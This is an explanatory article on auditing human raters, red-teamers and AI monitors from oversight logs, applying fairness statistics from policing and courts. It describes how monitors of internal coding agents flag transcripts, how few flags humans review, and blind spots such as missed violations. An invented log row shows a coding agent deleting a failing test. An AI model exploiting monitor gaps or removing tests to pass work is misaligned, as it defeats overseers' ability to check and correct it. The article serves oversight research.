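# Auditing human and AI overseers from records of their decisions

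## What an oversight log records

Companies that develop AI systems rely on overseers, which are people and AI systems that judge whether an output, an action or an account breaks a rule. Each judgment normally leaves an entry in a database, and these entries form an oversight log, or enforcement log. Auditors can use the log to check whether overseers are biased against one group of cases or treat equivalent cases differently. Most of the statistical methods for these audits come from research on police officers, judges and human raters.

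Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for action. They warn that human overseers miss bad outputs and can introduce inaccuracies and biases. Overseers therefore need checking too. Some oversight happens in real time, on single outputs. Systemic oversight, as the paper calls it, examines aggregate data over days or weeks and can detect unfairness between groups that no single decision would reveal. Auditing an oversight log applies systemic oversight to the overseers.

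### Raters, red-teamers and monitors

A human rater reads an AI system's outputs and grades them, compares them or marks the ones that break a policy. Developers use the results to train and evaluate models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the safety filters' blocking and logging on those platforms. Without those logs, nobody could find the dangerous exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

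A red-teamer tries to make an AI system misbehave and records whether it did. Red-teamers choose their own cases, so their success rate depends as much on the attacks they try as on the system. Their tests can also appear in other logs. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from internal red-teaming. An auditor who could not tell tests from real work would overestimate how often the agents misbehave.

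An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reviews what users or other AI systems do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how frontier companies use monitors on their own agents. The monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and choose a response.

The log lines below are invented, one for each kind of overseer, with the fields an auditor would hope to find.

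| Field | Human rater | Red-teamer | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Chatbot answer about cleaning products | Attempt 38 to make a coding agent reveal a password | Coding agent deletes a test file |
| Group | Question in Spanish | Role-play attack | Request in English |
| Overseer | Rater 0417 | Red-teamer 12 | Monitor version 3, prompt 9, threshold 0.70 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:12 | 9 March 2026, 10:40 | 9 March 2026, 23:05 |
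| Decision | Flag: unsafe | Flag: attack succeeded | Flag: score 0.83 |
| Reason | "Omits the warning about fumes" | "Password appears in the output" | "Removes a failing test without permission" |
| Later review | Another rater disagreed; flag stands | Attack worked in 2 of 5 repeats | Human reviewer overturned it: the user had asked for the deletion |

The group is the property of a case that an auditor wants to compare across, such as language or topic. The auditor can use it only if someone recorded it or can reconstruct it. A staff number is enough to identify a person, but the entry for an AI monitor must include the model version, the instructions and the threshold, which is the level of estimated risk above which the monitor flags a case. If any of these changes, the monitor is a different overseer for statistical purposes.

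The reason field holds the overseer's own account, which may be incomplete. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, separates the recorded characteristics of a case, such as age and charge, from what a judge can see but the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Two cases whose entries match in every field may have looked quite different to the person deciding. This is less of a problem with AI monitors if the company keeps the transcripts, because the auditor can then read exactly what the monitor read.

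People review very few flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies' disclosures. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and after automated filtering, people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. For OpenAI, the disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories went to review.

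AI systems can do some of the reviewing instead. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one model judged how severe the misbehaviour in each transcript was, and a second model, acting as a sceptical verifier, checked every case the judge flagged as severe. The verifier wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to invalidate the judge's ruling. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions. This kind of check can remove wrong flags but not find severe cases the judge missed, because the verifier receives only the flagged ones.

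### Logging and oversight duties in the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this record-keeping, but does not yet. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are those with uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and those in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Commission's text of *Article 26* gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

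The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires a system's design to let its human overseers understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe halt. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

Lawmakers have postponed all of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

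For most high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of a log but does not specify its fields. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The log does not have to record whether the verifiers agreed, or why. It also does not have to include the input data of searches that found no match, so an auditor with only the minimum log could not look for people the system failed to recognise.

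*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs are insufficient for compliance because they concentrate on system events (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors), while many serious failures arise from how people delegate work to an AI system and how they oversee it. It is unclear whether regulators will read Article 12 so strictly. The criticism seems right at least for auditing overseers, because an auditor cannot assess a decision that the log does not record.

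### Decision, outcome and ground truth

The decision is whether the overseer flagged the case or let it pass. Ground truth is whether the case really broke the rule. An outcome is whatever somebody recorded afterwards, such as a reviewer overturning the flag or a user winning an appeal. Auditors usually have to use the outcome in place of ground truth, and it can be a poor substitute. The risk scores that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review are meant to predict rearrest, a new conviction or a missed court date. Someone who commits another crime and escapes arrest is recorded as not having reoffended. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the same misleading transcript as the monitor may repeat the monitor's mistake, so that the decision and outcome in the log agree but are both wrong.

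A decision also depends on more than a prediction. Judges weigh deterrence and retribution along with the risk of reoffending. An overseer who thinks a case is only 30% likely to involve a violation may still be right to flag it, if missing a violation would do far more damage than a wasted review.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI monitor reviews 20,000 actions by AI agents. Users requested 10,000 of them in English (group A) and 10,000 in another language (group B). The base rate, or share of actions that break a rule, is 2% in group A and 4% in group B. The monitor flags 80% of the real violations in each group, which is its sensitivity. It leaves 99% of the innocent actions unflagged, which is its specificity, so its false positive rate is 1%.

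| | Group A (English) | Group B (other language) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Real violations | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Violations flagged | 160 (80% of 200) | 320 (80% of 400) |
| Violations missed | 40 | 80 |
| Innocent actions | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| Innocent actions flagged | 98 (1% of 9,800) | 96 (1% of 9,600) |
| All flags | 258 | 416 |
| Hit rate | 160 / 258 = 62% | 320 / 416 = 77% |

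The hit rate is the share of flags that prove correct. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, it equals

$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

For group A, the share of flags that are correct is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.0098), or 62%. The monitor has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, so the difference in base rates alone makes it flag group B 1.6 times as often and makes its flags there correct more often. An auditor might take the higher flag rate for disparate impact (an unjustified difference in how groups fare).

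Base rates of 2% and 4% may well be too high. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand. If only 0.1% of the actions in a group of 10,000 broke a rule, the same monitor would catch 8 of the 10 violations and wrongly flag about 100 innocent actions, so its hit rate, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 7%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't reveal this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, a monitor that never flagged anything in group A would be 98% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the actual monitor.

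An auditor cannot see most of the table. The log records the 258 and 416 flags and, if reviewers have correctly checked every flag, that 160 and 320 of them were violations. The missed violations are among more than 19,000 unflagged actions that nobody examined, so the log for group A would fit a much less sensitive monitor equally well. If 400 of the actions in group A were violations and the monitor caught 160 of them, the flags and the hit rate would be the same and the false positive rate would still be about 1%, but the sensitivity would be 40% instead of 80%.

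The figures that companies publish leave a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that staff construct to contain harmful actions), but not how many of these attacks get past the later filters to a human reviewer. That number could be much lower. If a monitor flags 80% of attacks and a filter then discards half of those flags, only 40% of attacks reach a reviewer.

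Changing the threshold also moves sensitivity and the false positive rate in the same direction. Suppose a lower threshold raises the monitor's sensitivity to 90% and its false positive rate to 3%. In group A it now catches 180 violations instead of 160 but raises 294 false flags instead of 98, and the hit rate drops from 62% to 38%. Statistics can't determine whether catching 20 more violations is worth 196 more false flags. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and auditors should hesitate to call a threshold they dislike an error.

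Two measures describe a monitor's scores without fixing a threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for the risk scores that courts use before trial. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rates of violation. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 0.10 are violations. Both measures require ground truth for unflagged cases as well as flagged ones, which an ordinary log does not contain.

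### Bias and noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction, either across all cases or within one group of them. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases. Two raters might each score the severity of one output on three separate days, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the correct score is 5. The first rater gives 7 every time and so has a bias of two points and no noise. The second gives 3, 5 and 7, which average to the correct score, and so has no bias but considerable noise. The average squared error is 4 for the first rater and about 2.7 for the second. In general, this error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so removing one leaves the other.

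Auditors need different evidence to detect noise and bias. Repeated decisions on the same case reveal noise even when nobody knows the right answer, but detecting bias requires a benchmark. Most logs hold one decision per case, so they barely show noise. If a monitor would flag a borderline action in six runs out of ten, the log contains only a single entry, which looks as firm as any other.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use "noise" more narrowly, to mean irrelevant cues such as a defendant's demeanour or a judge's fatigue. Such cues are one cause of noise in the wider sense. They lead to bias when they correlate with group membership. For example, a monitor would be biased against group B if it treated slightly awkward phrasing as suspicious and group B's requests contained more of it.

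### What carries over from police and courts

Police officers, judges and AI overseers all make many discretionary decisions and learn the outcomes of only some. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, and a reviewer who opens only flagged transcripts never finds out what the monitor missed. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. It has the same form in human and AI oversight, so methods that work around it in one can work in the other if their assumptions hold there too.

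Ground truth is often harder to establish for AI systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focus on criminal risk scores because a missed court date or a new offence is a comparatively clear benchmark. Whether an agent's summary of its own work was deceptive is often a matter of opinion, and the people who write the rule may disagree.

AI monitors have one large advantage for auditors: the same monitor can be run again on the same case, or with one detail changed, which is impossible with a judge who remembers the case. AI can also review old records. Anthropic swept 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The sweep found an incident from January, but not until August. A company can use such sweeps to review cases that passed without comment the first time, but only if it has kept the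 transcripts. To test the original monitor, it must also have kept that version.

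## Comparing how often each group is flagged

The simplest way to audit an oversight log is to compare the share of cases that overseers flagged in each group. This is called the benchmark test. Its raw form compares whole groups, such as all the actions that users requested in English and all those requested in another language. In its adjusted form, the auditor first tries to make the groups comparable, either by leaving out some cases or by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates how decisions differ between groups among cases that are alike in their other recorded details.

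An auditor of a bank might compare the minority share of loan recipients with the minority share of applicants above a minimum credit rating. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, point out that deciding who belongs in this "qualified pool" is like deciding which variables to control for in a regression.

In the running example, the AI monitor flagged 258 of 10,000 actions in group A (English) and 416 of 10,000 in group B (another language). The flag rates are 2.58% and 4.16%, so the gap is 1.58 percentage points and the ratio is 1.6. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 2.1 points. This interval assumes that the actions are independent, and it should be wider if a few accounts produced most of them. The monitor's error rates are nevertheless the same in both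 groups.

### Disparate impact in US law

Much of the thinking about such gaps comes from US discrimination law, which recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, and a claimant generally has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. The Constitution does not prohibit disparate impact, so it is unlawful only where a statute prohibits it, mainly in employment, housing and credit.

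The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma for some jobs, and its Black employees were much less likely to have one. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. But the diploma had little to do with how well people did the work, and the Supreme Court ruled the requirement unlawful.

*Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel) describes the three steps that courts now follow. First, the claimant must show that a policy affects a group disproportionately. The defendant must then justify the policy by a legitimate goal. If the defendant does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective policy that harms the group less. A raw benchmark test is evidence for the first step only.

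Courts in employment cases often screen for a disproportionate effect with the four-fifths rule, under which a gap is large enough to matter if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's. For example, if 60% of white candidates pass a promotion test, a pass rate below 48% for Black candidates would violate the rule.

With an oversight log, the result depends on whether the auditor counts flagged or unflagged actions. The rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, which here means going unflagged. The monitor leaves 97.42% of group A's actions unflagged and 95.84% of group B's, a ratio of 98%, so it passes easily. It would have to flag more than 22% of group B's actions to fail. If the rule were applied to flag rates instead, the monitor would clearly fail, because group A's rate is 62% of group B's. When flags are rare, the rule in its original form will miss almost any disparity,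 so an auditor should compare flag rates. Those ratios are unstable in small samples, though. Three flags in 100 cases against five in 100 gives a ratio of 60%, which chance could easily produce.

The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate-impact law since 2025. Executive Order 14281, in the Federal Register (2025), made it national policy to eliminate this form of liability as far as possible. A Department of Justice rule (2025) then removed it from the department's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the federal guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal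 results regardless of likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. The Federal Trade Commission later gave up disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Title VII, the employment statute, has not changed. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistical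 gaps as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

Few of these laws are likely to apply to a monitor that reviews the actions of AI agents. An auditor can still sensibly follow the legal steps in order, first looking for a gap, then asking whether the purpose of the oversight explains it, and finally asking whether another monitor or threshold would work as well with a smaller gap.

### Omitted-variable bias

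In the running example, the whole gap arises because the overseer is meant to flag violations, and violations are twice as common in group B. The raw comparison omits ground truth, so it attributes the gap to group membership rather than to the difference in base rates. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, derived a formula for it in judges' decisions to release defendants before trial. The formula carries over to flags with a change of labels. For group A, let $b_A$ be the base rate, $s_A$ the sensitivity and $f_A$ the false positive rate. Its flag rate is then

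$$F_A = b_A s_A + (1-b_A) f_A = f_A + b_A (s_A - f_A)$$

and group B's has the same form. The raw gap is $F_B - F_A$.

Arnold and colleagues measure disparate impact by comparing members of the two groups who are alike in ground truth. For flags, that means comparing innocent cases with innocent cases and violations with violations, then weighting each difference by how common such cases are overall:

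$$\Delta = (1-\bar b)(f_B - f_A) + \bar b\,(s_B - s_A)$$

Here $\bar b$ is the base rate in both groups together. Omitted-variable bias is whatever remains of the raw gap after subtracting $\Delta$.

The second form of the flag rate shows how large that remainder is. Each extra point on a group's base rate adds $s - f$ points to its flag rate. The raw gap uses each group's own base rate, whereas $\Delta$ uses the overall rate for both. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of all cases, group B's base rate is above the overall rate by $p_A(b_B - b_A)$, and group A's is below it by $p_B(b_B - b_A)$. Multiplying each distance by that group's $s - f$ and adding the results gives

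$$\text{omitted-variable bias} = \left[p_A (s_B - f_B) + p_B (s_A - f_A)\right](b_B - b_A)$$

In the example, $s - f$ is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 in both groups, so the square bracket is 0.79 whatever the groups' shares. The 2-point difference in base rates therefore contributes 0.79 × 2 = 1.58 points, which is the entire gap, and $\Delta$ is zero.

The bias grows with $s - f$, so a more accurate monitor tends to look worse on a raw benchmark test. A perfect monitor would flag 2% of group A and 4% of group B, a ratio of 2 instead of 1.6, while a monitor that flagged at random would show no gap. An auditor also can't rank monitors by their raw gaps. With the lower threshold considered earlier (90% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate in both groups), the gap would be 0.87 × 2 = 1.74 points, although $\Delta$ would still be zero.

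Now suppose the monitor really is harsher on group B and wrongly flags 2% of that group's innocent actions instead of 1%. It then raises 512 flags for group B, and the gap grows to 2.54 points, of which 0.97 are disparate impact and 1.57 are omitted-variable bias. An auditor who saw only the total gap would correctly conclude that the monitor is harsher on group B but would overstate the disparate impact by a factor of more than two.

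The bias can also hide unfairness. Suppose that 4% of actions in group A and 2% in group B were violations, and the monitor caught 80% of them in each group. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent actions in group A and 2.6% in group B, it would flag about 4.15% of all actions in each group. The raw test would find no difference, even though an innocent user in group B would face 2.6 times the risk of a false flag.

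For the same reason, equal flag rates are a poor target. To cut group B's flags in the original example from 416 to 258, the company would have to drop 158. If it dropped them at random, about 120 would be real violations. The Office of Legal Counsel makes a similar complaint about employers, citing the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. This is a strong objection to targets based on raw gaps, but a much weaker one to auditing a gap to find its cause.

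An auditor cannot calculate the bias from an ordinary log, because the log does not contain the base rates and sensitivities used in the formula. The bias disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the overseer's flags are unrelated to real violations, and an auditor cannot safely assume either.

### Included-variable bias

The usual remedy for omitted variables is to control for more of them. An auditor might compare only actions of the same type, by accounts of the same age, with the same permissions. Grossman and colleagues call the extreme version a "kitchen-sink" regression, in which the auditor controls for every recorded characteristic and treats any remaining difference between groups as discrimination.

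Controlling for a variable can also hide discrimination. In *Griggs*, the diploma requirement kept Black employees out, so a regression that compared only people with the same education would have reduced or removed the gap and concealed the requirement's effect. Jung and colleagues, who take the argument from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, call this included-variable bias. Their other example is redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would show no discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

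Oversight logs contain variables of this kind. The most tempting is probably the count of an account's previous flags, which the same monitor produced, though it looks like a fair measure of the account's record. Suppose the monitor used to mistake group B's slightly awkward phrasing for evasion, so many innocent accounts in group B now carry an old flag. The monitor treats an old flag as suspicious, and it flags 10% of actions from accounts that have one and 2% from other accounts. Suppose also that real violations are equally common in both groups, and no more common in accounts with an old flag than in those without.

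| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from accounts with an old flag | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged (10%) | 100 | 400 |
| Actions from other accounts | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Flagged (2%) | 180 | 120 |
| All flags | 280 (2.8%) | 520 (5.2%) |

The raw gap is 2.4 points, all of it unjustified. If the auditor controls for old flags, the gap disappears, because in both groups the monitor flags 10% of actions from accounts with an old flag and 2% of the rest. Arnold and colleagues also give a formula for this error. It is minus the effect of the control variable on decisions (8 points) times the difference in how common the variable is in the two groups (40% minus 10%). The result is −2.4 points, which exactly cancels the true gap. Real cases are usually less extreme. In the New York bail data, controlling for characteristics such as criminal history and crime type reduced the estimated unwarranted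 disparity by 17%.

Deciding whether to include a variable is often hard. If old flags did predict new violations, leaving them out would bring back omitted-variable bias. Postcodes pose the same problem for lenders because they can both indicate risk and stand in for race. Ayres suggested including such variables but capping their influence at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues reply that a specific cap is difficult to choose and defend in practice.

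### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose estimating the cap from the data. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, uses each variable only to the extent that it predicts the outcome the decision-maker is supposed to care about. It has three steps.

1. Estimate each case's risk, which for an overseer is the probability of a violation given everything on record. The model may include group membership itself, because leaving it out can distort the estimates. Women, for instance, reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without sex would overstate their risk.
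2. Compare decisions between groups, controlling for this one number and nothing else.
3. Test how far the result would change if the decision-makers had seen some relevant factor that the data omit.

For flags, the second step fits the model

$$\Pr(\text{flag}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\theta_{\text{group}} + g(\text{risk})\right)$$

The function $g$ allows the flag rate to rise with risk in whatever pattern the data show. The inverse logit turns a number on the log-odds scale into a probability between 0 and 1. Group A is the baseline, with $\theta$ set to zero. A positive $\theta$ for group B means the overseer flags group B's cases more often than equally risky cases in group A.

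In the example with the old flags, the risk model would give old flags no weight because they do not predict violations. All actions would then have the same estimated risk, and the second step would compare flag rates of 5.2% and 2.8%. The odds of a flag are 1.9 times as high in group B, so $\theta$ is about 0.64 and shows the gap that the ordinary regression hid.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, measuring risk as the chance of finding a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people of similar risk. The disparities were substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded variable, which is what included-variable bias would produce. Grossman and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1.5 million stops in California in 2022, measuring risk as the chance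 of finding contraband. They also addressed the third legal step by simulating policies that search everyone above a fixed level of estimated risk. Some of these policies would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities.

For every case, the auditor needs the group, the decision and whatever the overseer could see. For AI monitors, saved transcripts can supply most of what the overseer could see. The auditor also needs ground truth for enough cases to train the risk model, and a model trained only on flagged cases may be badly wrong about unflagged ones. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions would help, but 1,000 such actions from group A in the running example would contain only about four violations.

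The monitor's own score cannot serve as the risk estimate. If the monitor flags everything above 0.70, two actions with the same score always get the same decision, so the gap is zero even if the monitor is biased. Reviewers' verdicts are also unsafe as ground truth if the reviewers share the monitor's biases. If they uphold flags more readily when an account has an old flag, the risk model will learn that old flags predict violations, and its estimates will reintroduce included-variable bias.

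Researchers also disagree about what makes two cases alike. Arnold and colleagues compare cases with the same ground truth, while risk-adjusted regression compares cases with the same estimated risk. Grossman and colleagues argue that the first approach can make a faultless decision-maker look biased. Suppose an overseer can distinguish only between risky actions, which break a rule half the time, and safe ones, which do so 1% of the time. It flags every risky action and no others. Group A has 100 risky actions in 1,000, and group B has 200 in 1,000. The false positive rate is then 5% in group A and 11% in group B, and $\Delta$ is about 6 points. Controlling for risk leaves no gap, because the overseer treats equal risks equally.

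Grossman and colleagues conclude that differences in error rates are generally unsuitable for measuring disparate impact. That seems right for judging whether the overseer applied one standard. But innocent users in group B are still twice as likely to be flagged, and a company might reasonably want to know that and look for better evidence to separate them from violators. Economists call such cases statistical discrimination, and Arnold and colleagues deliberately count them as disparate impact.

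The two measures can conflict even in the running example. Suppose the monitor requires equally strong evidence to flag an action in either language. Because violations are more common in group B, the same evidence implies a higher risk there. The monitor therefore flags group A's actions at a lower risk, and a risk-adjusted regression would show it as harsher on group A, even though it flags that group less often.

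### Parity gaps in four commercial classifiers

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) applied the benchmark test to four AI overseers, all commercial classifiers that mark text as safe or unsafe: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, Google Cloud's moderation service and Clarifai's. Companies use such classifiers to moderate social media and to screen the data that customers use to train language models.

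Most of the test material came from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for the identities they concern, such as gender or ethnicity. The researchers added 1,147 political comments from Reddit, which three graduate students labelled as left-leaning or right-leaning. For each Jigsaw category, the researchers chose a majority group (male, white, heterosexual and, for disability, physical disability) and merged the rest into a minority group.

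Their first measure, the demographic parity difference, is the raw benchmark test, the absolute difference between the two groups' flag rates. The second, conditional statistical parity, adds one control by taking the same difference only among comments that another language model had classified as negative towards the group they mention.

OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps overall and Google's the smallest. On the raw measure, OpenAI's gaps were 3.3 percentage points for disability, 5.1 for ethnicity, 7.4 for gender and 13.2 for sexual orientation. All four classifiers had large gaps for sexual orientation. Among comments about both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for ethnicity doubled to 10.4 points, while its gap for gender fell to 3.5.

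The gaps alone do not support Achara and Chhabra's description of the classifiers as "highly unfair and biased" on sexual orientation. If comments about gay and bisexual people in the collection contain more abuse than comments about heterosexual people, an accurate classifier should flag them more often. If $s - f$ is 0.79, as in the running example, a difference of about 17 points in the base rates would account for the entire 13.2-point gap. The published measure is also an absolute value, so it does not show which group the classifier flagged more. The labels identify the people a comment is about, who may not include its author. A gap might therefore reflect how the classifier treats a topic, even if it treats authors from different groups the same way.

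Even with its control for negativity, the second measure does not establish whether the classifiers are biased. A comment can be negative about a group without breaking a rule. The model that judged negativity may also be biased, and if the classifiers share its biases, controlling for its judgments would hide those biases.

A small gap doesn't show that a moderator is good either. The study's fairness baseline labels comments safe or unsafe at random, which gives it almost perfect parity but makes it useless as a moderator. Google's classifier came close to that baseline on parity, but it also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others, possibly because some of its 16 categories have little to do with safety. The gaps also depend on the threshold. When the researchers raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective's gaps shrank and Google's grew. Perspective's developers recommend 0.7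 or higher, so the researchers arguably tested it at the wrong setting in the main comparison.

The classifiers were also sensitive to wording. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to rewrite the comments. OpenAI's classifier then flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before, although when 100 harmful Reddit comments were checked by hand, only 16 had become harmless. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from the style of the comments rather than their content.

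The study does show that these versions of the classifiers flagged comments about different groups at different rates, in one case by 13 points. That is a good reason to look further, and the Jigsaw comments already have the labels needed for a better test. An auditor could compare how often each classifier flagged comments about each group, using only comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. If the raters' labels are right, a gap there could not come from some groups' comments containing more abuse than others'.

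## Comparing how often flags prove right

The benchmark test can mislead when violations are more common in one group. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which instead compares how often decisions turn out well. For an oversight log, this means comparing hit rates, the share of each group's flags that prove right. If group B's hit rate is lower than group A's, the overseer may have flagged group B on weaker evidence.

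### Becker's argument

In *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) explained the idea with mortgages. Researchers at the time compared how often banks rejected minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker thought this was the wrong method and that they should ask whether loans to minority borrowers earned more than loans to white borrowers. A prejudiced bank would accept a white applicant who was barely worth lending to and reject an equally promising Black applicant. The Black applicants it accepted would then be better risks on average, so it would profit more from them.

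When the decision is unwelcome, as with a search or a flag, bias against a group shows up as a low success rate rather than a high one. A prejudiced police officer needs less evidence before searching members of the group, whereas a prejudiced bank demands more evidence before lending to them.

Applied to flags, the argument has four premises:

1. The overseer estimates how likely each case is to be a violation and flags every case above a threshold.
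2. An unbiased overseer uses the same threshold for every group.
3. The hit rate depends only on the threshold, so equal thresholds give equal hit rates and a lower threshold gives a lower one.
4. The log correctly records which flags were hits, in every group.

If all of these conditions hold, a lower hit rate in group B means that the overseer set a lower threshold for group B. The auditor needs only the flags and the verdicts on them, and can ignore the unflagged cases and whatever else the overseer saw. It also doesn't matter if group B breaks the rule more often, since an unbiased overseer would flag that group more often. However, the hit rate also depends on factors other than the threshold.

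### Infra-marginality

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a counterexample to the outcome test. Suppose police can easily distinguish white drivers with a 1% chance of carrying contraband from those with a 75% chance, and Black drivers with a 1% chance from those with a 50% chance. If officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race, searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The test then indicates bias against Black drivers, although officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

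Becker's reasoning concerns marginal cases, those that only just cross the threshold. The hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it, and these "infra-marginal" cases can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the threshold. In this example, the hit rates contain no information about the thresholds. They would still be 75% and 50% if officers were harsher on white drivers, searching them at a threshold of 5% and Black drivers at 40%.

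Something similar may have happened in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues estimated that officers searched Black drivers at a lower threshold (a 6% chance of finding contraband, against 9% for white drivers), although the hit rates alone would suggest bias against white drivers. They suggest that a small number of Black drivers were very likely to be carrying contraband, perhaps because it was in plain view, and raised the hit rate for Black drivers.

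### Attempts to repair the test

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, defended the comparison of hit rates with a model in which drivers and police respond to each other. A driver weighs the benefit of carrying drugs, *u*, against the harm of a conviction, *j*. An officer wants to find drugs, but each search carries a burden *t*, measured as a fraction of the value of a find. If a recognisable type of driver carried drugs with a probability above *t*, officers would always search that type, and its members would stop carrying. If the probability were below *t*, officers would never search them, and more would start. In equilibrium, officers search each type with probability *u*/(*u* + *j*), and every type carries drugs with probability exactly *t*. No driver is then far above the search threshold *t*, so the hit rate equals *t*.

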